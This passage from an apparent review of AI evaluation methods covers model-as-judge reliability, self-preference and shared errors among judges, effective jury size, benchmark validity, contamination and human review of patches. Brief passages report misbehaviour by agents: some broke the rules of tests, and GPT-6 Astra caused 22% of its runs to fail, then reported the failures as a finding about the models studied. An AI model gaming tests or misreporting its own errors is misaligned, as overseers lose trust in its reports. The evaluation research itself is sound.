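A rubric of general criteria helps much less. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) had two models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers three times each, from 0 to 100, for correctness, clarity and similar qualities. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers and Qwen for 92.3%, but their correlations with the average of nine human raters were only 0.28 and 0.34. On average, LLaMA scored the answers 23 points too high and Qwen 10 points too high. Both did best on factual questions,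 with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68, and poorly on reasoning, with correlations of 0.08 and 0.13. The judges are old and small, and the answers came from GPT-2, a far weaker model, so the results are weak evidence about current frontier judges.

Giving a model judge the correct answers can remove nearly all the difficulty of grading short factual answers. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge with the correct answers agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of questions with one answer, 99.3% of those with several and all of the ambiguous ones. But the reference answers must be complete, because judges that rely on them alone reject correct answers that they leave out, as *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes. It also notes that judges without a reference tend to accept too many wrong answers.

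### Judging and solving

Without a reference answer, a judge has to work out which answer is right. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested how closely this depends on being able to solve the problem. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each of the 350 resulting pairs contains a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, so differences in style give a judge little help. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and got no credit for a pair if its two verdicts conflicted.

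Tan and colleagues also had the judges solve the problems themselves. The table gives the percentage correct for three of the models.

| Model | Math: solving | Math: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging | All: solving | All: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 75% | 74% | 60% | 55% | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61% | 66% | 88% | 64% | 65% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38% | 64% | 64% | 26% | 40% | 47% |

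Overall, models judged about as well as they solved. But a judge choosing between two answers can be right half the time by guessing, and a solver usually can't, so 57% is a weaker result for a judge than 55% is for a solver. Checking was easier than solving in mathematics, where one false step can reveal that an answer is wrong. It was harder in coding, perhaps because a judge that only reads a program has to work out how it would run on unusual inputs. The comparison used only 56 math pairs and 42 coding pairs, but all the models tested showed this difference between math and coding.

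A judge's accuracy depends on how hard the questions are for that judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy as a judge was 64% on the original pairs and 45% on new pairs that Tan and colleagues built from questions on which it was unreliable. The original questions are easy for newer models. Norman and colleagues, who counted a single verdict per pair, found that GPT-4o picked the correct answer 67% of the time, compared with 96% for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

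Those scores show that current judges can grade problems that were hard for models in 2024, but evaluators mostly need grades for problems that are hard for current models. On harder material, some judges are evidently still much better than others. *RankJudge* (2026), a newer benchmark, tests judges on pairs of long conversations in which one is worse by design. The ratings of 21 frontier judges span nearly 1,200 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess in which a 400-point gap corresponds to odds of ten to one.

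### Human ratings as the standard

Low agreement can also result from inconsistent human ratings. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which human raters agreed with one another only 63% of the time on MT-Bench and 66% on another set of chat answers. Tiwari's nine raters, by contrast, had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another, which is unusually high for ratings of open-ended text.

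Feng and colleagues avoided human labels by testing whether judges contradict themselves. For each of 650 questions, a judge compared all 15 pairs of six answers in both orders. One measure was the share of pairs for which the judge's preference changed when the order was reversed. The other was the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking. For example, if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one verdict must change.

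When all six answers came from the same model, and so were close in quality, even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted themselves on nearly a quarter of the pairs. Having judges write their own rubric before comparing the answers reduced contradictions by 16%. Human raters were no better, contradicting themselves on up to 33% of pairs in complex tasks. Across 13 models, more consistent judges tended to be more accurate on benchmarks with correct labels, with rank correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9. But the test cannot detect a judge that applies a bad standard consistently, such as always preferring the more confident answer.

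For some kinds of work, the standard is a matter of taste or professional judgment. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) compared model judges with human panels on marketing ideas and found rank correlations typically no higher than 0.35. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) found that a model's grades on a Polish legal qualification exam differed substantially from those of the human examiners. Disagreement over a marketing idea may mean only that tastes differ, but the examiners' grades decide who qualifies, so a model that departs from them is in practice giving the wrong grade.

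### From single grades to rankings

An evaluator who wants to know which of two models is better does not need every grade to be right. Suppose Model X answers 80% of questions correctly and Model Y answers 60%. A judge accepts 70% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so 30% of its grades are wrong. The share of answers it accepts is

share accepted = 0.7 × share correct + 0.3 × share wrong

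which gives 62% for X and 54% for Y. The ranking is right, although the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 8, so the evaluator needs more questions to be sure of it. A small sample of expert grades could help to recover the true scores.

This works only if the judge treats both models alike. If Y's mistakes are more persuasive and the judge accepts 60% of them, Y's share rises to 66% and Y overtakes X, an error that adding more questions would not correct.

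Partial credit can also lead a judge to rank models wrongly. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that if a judge scores every model the same way, its scores are enough to identify the right ranking when answers have two possible true scores, but not when they have three or more. Suppose that wrong, half-right and correct answers deserve 0, 0.5 and 1, and that a judge gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 on average. A model whose answers are always half right deserves 0.5 but receives 0.2. A model that is correct 40% of the time and wrong otherwise deserves 0.4 but receives 0.42. The judge wrongly ranks the second model higher, even though it scores both the same way.

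Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, compared grades and rankings on the same data. They took 4,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, and had five judges compare the same answers. They then ranked the nine models once by the votes and once by each judge's verdicts. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings match. Here it is the share of the 36 pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in the opposite order.

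| Judge | Kappa with votes | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

Two judges with low kappas reproduced the human ranking almost exactly. A kappa of 0.30 partly reflects the noise in single votes, since another user might have voted the other way. This noise averages out over many comparisons. On 22 of the 23 pairs of models with a clear gap in the votes, 25 verdicts from either judge were enough to reliably identify the model users preferred. On eight of the 23 pairs, doing the same with human votes would have taken at least 50.

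Even with more verdicts, the other judges failed to settle on the users' favorite for some of the 23 pairs: six for Claude Sonnet 5.5, eight for Claude Opus 5.5 and 16 for GPT-6 Luna. Han and Kim ran GPT-6 Luna with its reasoning switched off, which may account for its result. The two larger Claude models may apply different criteria from the users, for example by putting correctness ahead of presentation, and the votes cannot show whose criteria are better.

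### Models that rank one another

Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, had models rank one another without human votes or known answers. They started from the idea that both an expert and a reasonably knowledgeable person can spot a novice. They took models in groups of three, had each one assess the other two, and identified the weakest. Repeating this over many groups gave rankings close to the true ones on summarization, multiple-choice questions and dialogue.

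In *AutoBench*, by Loi, Muià and colleagues (2025), twelve open models also write the questions. In each of 40 rounds, one model writes a task, and all twelve answer it and mark the answers. An answer's score is the weighted sum of its marks, and a judge's weight is proportional to the average score its own answers have earned so far. The method thus assumes that models that answer well also judge well. The JudgeBench results support this assumption, since the models that solved more of the problems were also the better judges, both overall and in coding. AutoBench's final ranking had a rank correlation of 0.78 with MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, and 0.63 with GPQA, a set of hard science questions. With gpt-oss-20b as the only judge, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.59. Because only twelve models were ranked, the small difference on GPQA is weak evidence that the full panel judges better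 than one model.

*Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) compares self-assessment, peer judgment and test scores on the same answers. Twelve models answered 264 of TruthfulQA's questions on common misconceptions and graded every answer from 1 to 10 without seeing which model had written it. The average grade from a model's eleven peers had a correlation of 0.90 with its accuracy, compared with 0.54 for the average grade it gave its own answers. On 611 school math problems, the correlation between peer grades and accuracy was 0.87.

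The comparison is somewhat unfair to self-assessment. Some models graded much more strictly than others. This has little effect on the peer ranking, because any two models share ten of their eleven graders, but it directly affects the self-grade ranking, where each model has a different grader. The peer ranking also uses an average of eleven grades, which has the same advantage over a single opinion as the averaged exam forecasts in Blandfort and Pawar's study. The result therefore does not show that any one peer judges a model better than the model judges itself.

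Giving judges a reference answer seems to affect rankings less than individual grades. In *League of LLMs* (2025), the model that sets a question also provides the answer. When the researchers hid that answer from the judges, the scores changed somewhat but the models' ranking stayed largely the same.

Peer prediction, a method from game theory, scores an answer without grades, by how much it helps to predict other participants' answers. The principle is that informed answers to the same question have more in common than guesses do. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model made the predictions used to score three Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Scores rose with model size and, across subject areas, with accuracy. A weak model could therefore help to rank much stronger ones, although these three were easy to rank because they came from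 one family and differed greatly in size.

All these checks rely on known answers or existing rankings. Margalit and colleagues also had the models grade 420 questions that they had written themselves, many of them open-ended, but the strong correlations on TruthfulQA and school mathematics may not hold for that set. Without known answers, a high peer score shows only that other models approve of the work, and they may approve of a mistake they would have made too.

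## Favoritism and shared mistakes among model judges

A model's judgment of another model is weaker evidence if the judge favors certain models and raises their grades, or if it makes the same mistakes as the model it is judging. Shared mistakes let wrong answers pass and make agreement among several judges less convincing than it looks.

### Self-preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, provided early evidence that models prefer their own writing. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles, then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person, without saying who wrote either one. In separate prompts, they asked the model which summary was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time.

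The researchers had no human ratings of the summaries, so they checked whether the models' judgments were consistent with each other. If GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 70% chance of being better than Llama 2's, a judge with the same standards would give Llama 2's summaries a 30% chance. If Llama 2 instead gives them 50%, the two figures add up to 120%, and at least one of the models favors its own summaries. The sum exceeded 100% for every pair of models.

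Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models prefer their own summaries because they recognize them. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, which raised accuracy above 90%, and self-preference rose in proportion. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also tended to prefer whichever summary was labeled as theirs, even when the label was false. The researchers treat these results as evidence, but not proof, that self-recognition causes self-preference.

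### Separating favoritism from quality

A strong model that prefers its own answers may be right to do so. If its answers are better than a rival's 70% of the time, a perfectly fair judge would also choose them 70% of the time. This mattered in a review experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, in which GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro each estimated the chance that its own and the other's patches were correct.

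| Judge | Average for GPT's patches | Average for Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, which looks like favoritism. But Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, by 19 points, and on the full set of 100 tasks GPT's patches did pass the tests more often, at 35% against 22%. Gemini was also the more generous judge. Averaging over both judges cancels both differences:

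self-preference = average rating of own work − average rating of the other's work

The first average is (74 + 72) ÷ 2 = 73%, and the second is (51 + 91) ÷ 2 = 71%. The difference, a self-preference of 2 points, is too small to detect with a sample of 25. Both judges were overconfident about both sets of patches, so self-preference cannot explain the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found.

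Tasks with checkable answers are another way to account for quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) measures how often a judge prefers its own answer when that answer is objectively worse. On a set of Python problems, the study's eleven open models did so in 40% to 68% of such cases on average.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that earlier findings of self-preference rely on questions the judge itself got wrong, where it may be unable to tell which answer is right, whoever wrote it. They therefore compare how often a judge picks its own wrong answers with how often it picks another model's. If the rates are 60% and 55%, only the 5-point difference can be self-preference. After this correction, 51% of the examples in the earlier findings remained statistically significant. Those examples accounted for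 about 90% of the total self-preference measured, so the correction mostly removed examples that had shown little of it.

When answers can't be checked against a standard, researchers can measure quality by other models' grades, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) does with three outside judges. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to 20 models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every model's answers to 100 questions on a scale of 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar.

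Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, seeing every pair in both orders. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times, and subtracted how often it chose a designated answer both times when two other models had written the pair:

self-preference = share of own answers chosen twice − share of designated answers chosen twice

Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored those of other models, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%, a self-preference of 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a 23-point preference for other models' answers, choosing its own only 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%.

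Seven of the 20 models often failed to pick the better of two clearly unequal answers, so their figures mean little. Of the other 13, six favored themselves by more than 8 points, four favored others by more than 8 points, and three fell in between. Models that wrote better answers were not reliably fairer judges.

Subtracting the baseline corrects for a judge's inconsistency but not for its preference for certain kinds of answers. Only one of two answers can win both times, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge was consistent. A judge that prefers long answers and writes long answers would still appear to favor itself. The two scoring models may also have had their own preferences, and the rank correlation between their scores was only 0.66. In a sample chosen to be difficult, people who grouped answers of similar quality agreed with the automated method on 79.8%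 of pairs.

More detailed instructions can reduce the bias. Yang, Hu and colleagues had four of the models that favored their own answers choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer chosen on most of these criteria won. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for ten recent judges. GPT-5.5 rated its own work 0.86 points higher than other models' work, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other differences. But labels identifying the author biased the judges in both directions, so hiding the author's name is an easy precaution.

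### Related models and students

Even if no model judges its own answers, a judge can still come from the same family as a model it judges. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied four families of open models, with one judge from each family comparing answers from all four. The answers from a judge's own family came from a different model in that family. "Support" in the table is the average share of a comparison that a judge awarded to a family, where 50% means no preference.

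| Family of the answers | Support from the judge in the same family | Average support from the other three judges | Difference | Uncorrected measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |

The corrected difference compares different judges' support for the same answers, and it shows the same bias in Qwen and Yi. The uncorrected measure compares one judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families. It makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi look fair, but only because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

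Where Awuni and colleagues had agreed human verdicts, accounting for them did not shrink the same-family effect. Familiarity may explain much of the effect. On average, judges gave each token of an answer from their own model family about twice the probability they gave tokens from other families. Adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%.

A judge can also favor models that learned from it. Developers often train a model on a stronger model's answers, and may then use the stronger model as the judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer the same 30,000 prompts, trained a separate copy of the small model Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and had both teachers compare the two students. They scored favoritism as the percentage by which a teacher's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two teachers' win rates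 for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the score is 20%, because 60% is 20% higher than the average of 50%.

The average excess was 23.6% when the teachers themselves judged. It fell to 8.9% when a closely related model replaced each teacher as judge, and to 2.8% with older models from the same companies. Favoritism isn't inevitable, since there was almost none in comparisons between students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

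Hiding names does not prevent this bias, which appeared even though the teachers could not reliably recognize their students' work. A small classifier could still tell three students' answers apart 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of their teachers. In a later test with a different judge replacing Gemini 1.5, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the excess for one pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. Outside evaluators will often not know that such a relationship exists, since most developers do not disclose what they trained on.

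### When models make the same mistakes

A judge with no stylistic preference will still favor a model that makes the same mistakes it does. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges marked 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% right compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model.

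To measure how alike two models are, Goel and colleagues use a variant of Cohen's kappa that corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

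*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared mistakes in more than 350 models. On one collection of multiple-choice results, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second collection, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, as did accurate models from different companies.

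These overlaps can substantially distort grades. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, and an evaluator uses its answers as the key for a weaker model that gets 50 right. Of the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, the weaker model gets 2 right, and on 11 of the other 18 it gives the same wrong answer as the judge. It loses credit for the 2 and gains credit for the 11, so it scores 59 instead of 50. A model that gets 90 right, including 12 that the judge gets wrong, would score only about 83 if it repeated the judge's wrong answers at the same rate. In real results, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

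Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and likewise found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend. Errors in the answer key could explain some of it, because when the key is wrong, all the models that know the right answer appear to make the same mistake.

Agreement can also come from shared optimism. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models for forecasts before the repairs, all three forecasts were on the same side of 50% for 87 of the 100 tasks. Only 13% of these agreements were correct. Since Gemini's average forecast was 99%, nearly all the agreements must have been predictions of success.

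After the search for bugs, the three models agreed on only 44% of tasks, and 38% of those agreements were correct. Lower forecasts alone would account for some of this improvement, because most of the patches failed. Even so, disagreement among the models was a useful warning that was missing before.

### The effective number of judges

The value of adding judges depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. Suppose each judge's error has variance s², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of the average of n judges' errors combines n terms for the individual judges and n(n − 1) terms for the pairs:

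variance of the average = (n × s² + n(n − 1) × r × s²) ÷ n² = s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

For m independent judges, the variance would be s² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally precise:

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 count as 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5 independent judges. As more judges are added, the effective number approaches 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation. For a correlation of 0.6, that limit is about 1.7.

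| Correlation of errors | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The formula treats all judges as equally accurate and all pairs of judges as equally correlated. It also covers only errors that vary from one answer to the next. If every judge marks essays one point too low, the average will also be one point too low, even if the judges' other errors are independent.

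### What juries gain in practice

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and an answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority opinion of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. On two other sets of questions, they were equivalent to 2.4 and 2.5.

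The jury's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time on the first set, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On the other two sets, the best judge beat the jury by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. Identifying the best judge requires some known answers, so the jury may still be the safer choice for an evaluator who has none. But unanimity was weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine judges agreed on the first set, they were wrong about one time in eleven, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never agree unanimously on a wrong answer.

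Kohli also tried weighting the votes, including by methods that used the correct answers, but no method closed more than 11% of the gap between the jury's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Earlier studies were more favorable to juries, but Kohli points out that a leading one compared the jury with its average member rather than its best.

A jury can outperform every member even when its votes are worth only a few independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project to label products for online shops, used 21 judge configurations, some from the same model family. The correlation between errors averaged 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, so the 21 votes were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The jury still outperformed each member. When judges are similarly accurate, 2.6 votes are better than one, but when one judge is much better than the rest, a jury that can outvote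 it is less accurate than that judge alone.

Asking the same model repeatedly adds much less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, formed juries from several verdicts by one model on pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. For Qwen3 models, the correlation between errors ranged from 0.94 to 0.97, so five verdicts provided little more information than one. The smallest of these models had an accuracy of 46.3% with one verdict, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

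That judge picked the better of two answers only 46.3% of the time. A majority vote of five such judges would be right only about 43% of the time even if their errors were independent, because voting improves accuracy only when judges are right more often than wrong. Juries of different models were also less accurate than they would have been with independent errors.

Judges built in different ways can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three ordinary model judges with Jev, a "decision model" that gives probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and writes no text. All four applied the same rubrics to essays, chatbot replies and other work that people had already graded. On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96.0% of the other judges' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with the 50.3% expected if the judges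 made errors independently.

On criteria with several grades, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human grades. For the essays, the average weighted kappa was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and people. Different standards may explain some of this gap. Jev and the ordinary judges graded lower than people on most of these sets, and the rubrics may have left out conventions that the human graders followed. A small set of human grades could correct an overall difference in standards, but more model judges could not.

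Rao and Callison-Burch also tested a cascade, which accepts Jev's confident verdicts and sends the rest to an ordinary judge. The best cascade was only 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the researchers set the confidence cutoff using the correct answers. With larger models as the second judge, the gain was at most 1.7 points. The main benefit was saving money, since the ordinary judges cost at least 16 times as much as Jev.

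A varied jury does more to balance favoritism. With one judge from each of the four families that Awuni and colleagues studied, every family has one judge inclined to favor it. Changing the make-up of this balanced jury changed the outcome of 18.5% of comparisons. The balance would not extend to a model from a fifth family, which would have no judge from its own family to favor it.

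## Studies of whether tests measure ability

Studies of self-report and model judges mostly treat test results as the ground truth, but test scores have errors too. Leaked questions and lenient scoring can raise a score above the model's real ability, while poor prompts, small budgets and refusals can lower it below that ability. Both kinds of error can affect the same score.

### The validity of benchmarks

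A benchmark has construct validity if its scores support claims about the ability it is supposed to measure. GSM8K, for example, is a set of school math problems meant to measure mathematical reasoning, and a model earns a point when its answer exactly matches the known one. A model can lose the point through an arithmetic mistake or earn it by remembering the answer, and the score doesn't reflect its reasoning in either case.

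Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how benchmark developers deal with this problem. From 46,114 papers at leading conferences up to 2024, they selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts divided up these papers and answered 21 questions about each.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
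| Gives evidence that it is valid | 53.4% |
| Compares results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the benchmarks that gave a definition defined something whose meaning people dispute, such as harmlessness. More than a quarter took at least some of their tasks from data that was easy to get, which can make a test unrepresentative in ways that are hard to see. For example, AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score on it does not predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

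The review shows how often developers follow good practice, but not how far their scores are from the truth. A benchmark with no published evidence of validity may still be valid. The experts' answers also involved some judgment. On 46 papers that two of them read, their agreement beyond chance was only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Measuring how far scores are from the truth requires comparing them with something closer to the real work.

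### Leaked questions and shortcuts

Contamination occurs when test items, or close paraphrases of them, end up in a model's training data. If a model has memorized the answers to a share c of the items and can solve a share a of the rest, then

score = c + (1 − c) × a

A model that can solve half of all new items but has memorized a fifth of the test will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. An evaluator can check for memorization by writing new items and comparing the scores. Bean and colleagues cite such a check on GSM8K, where models did significantly worse on similar new questions, probably because of contamination. The comparison is fair only if the new questions are no harder than the old ones.

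Benchmarks built from public code are especially exposed to contamination. SWE-bench Verified was supposed to be a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and only 500 were kept. OpenAI later stopped using SWE-bench Verified because of contamination and faulty tests. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation because so many of that benchmark's tasks were broken.

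Scores can also rise without a leak. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that any task precise enough for automatic scoring is also precise enough for a developer to train on. Some software platforms are now used for both testing and training, so a model may have practiced on thousands of tasks much like those in the test. Such a model has learned to do tasks of that kind, but its score doesn't show that it can do related work that nobody can score automatically. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medical exams, where always guessing raises a model's score but would be harmful in a clinic.

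A model can also pass a test by taking a shortcut. If the tests for a software repair check too little, an incomplete repair will pass. Experienced engineers reviewed suspect tasks in SWE-bench Pro for OpenAI, and for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the fault they reported most often was that the tests checked too little. In a parallel review by agents, the figure was 4.1%. METR and the UK AI Security Institute have both found in their own evaluations that some agents break the rules of the test.

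### Automatic scoring and human review

Code that passes its tests may still not be good enough for a project to accept. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents worked on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. They often wrote code that worked but couldn't be used as it was, because it lacked proper tests, broke formatting rules or was poorly written. The study covered only one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the code.

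A larger study followed, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it into main means accepting it. METR recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks, written by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the patches.

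Maintainers sometimes reject good work, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points lower than the models' automatic scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

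Some of the rejected patches were only untidy, but others did not fix the fault or broke other parts of the program, even though they had passed every test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected. This had little effect on the result. When maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 of the tasks, they found a good patch for only one task.

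The gap measures how often passing code was unacceptable as submitted, not the limit of what the models could do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would usually revise a patch after a review. METR expects better prompts to solve many of the quality problems. However, the maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests, which favored the models. Some evidence suggested that automatic scores were rising faster than acceptance rates, but this depended on which models METR included.

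### Benchmarks and real work

Most benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and everything needed to complete them, unlike much office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

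Three weeks earlier, Epoch had published a first round, *We tried to automate Epoch*, in which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Each task had a rubric listing what Epoch would expect from an employee, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely automate the task. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 on the index and GPT-6 Astra at 166, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 162.

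A model can meet 65% of requirements on average and still rarely complete a whole task. If a task has ten requirements and the model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten only about 1% of the time (0.65¹⁰). With a 95% chance on each, it will meet all ten about 60% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, and Hong and colleagues suspect that the models mostly met the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 put so much into it that the point was lost.

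These results are consistent with the index, which ranks models against one another but does not identify the score at which a model can do a particular job. The trial also understates how much of Epoch's work the models can do. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task from the first round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models master them, the remaining ones will always look difficult.

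The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including architecture, animation and data analysis. It consists of real freelance projects that professionals have already completed. People compare the model's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the model's work is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best rate rose from 2.5% when the index came out to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. The newer models also had better supporting software, so some of the rise may be due to better elicitation rather than better models.

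### Weak elicitation, small budgets and refusals

Real settings can also reveal abilities that benchmarks miss. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which required signing the app, writing a privacy policy, filling in forms and getting through Apple's review. The agent needed help once, when it forgot where it had stored some login details. In an automated test, that lapse could have made it fail the whole task. An agent can also fail because a website requires proof that it is human, or because it has sent too many requests in a short time.

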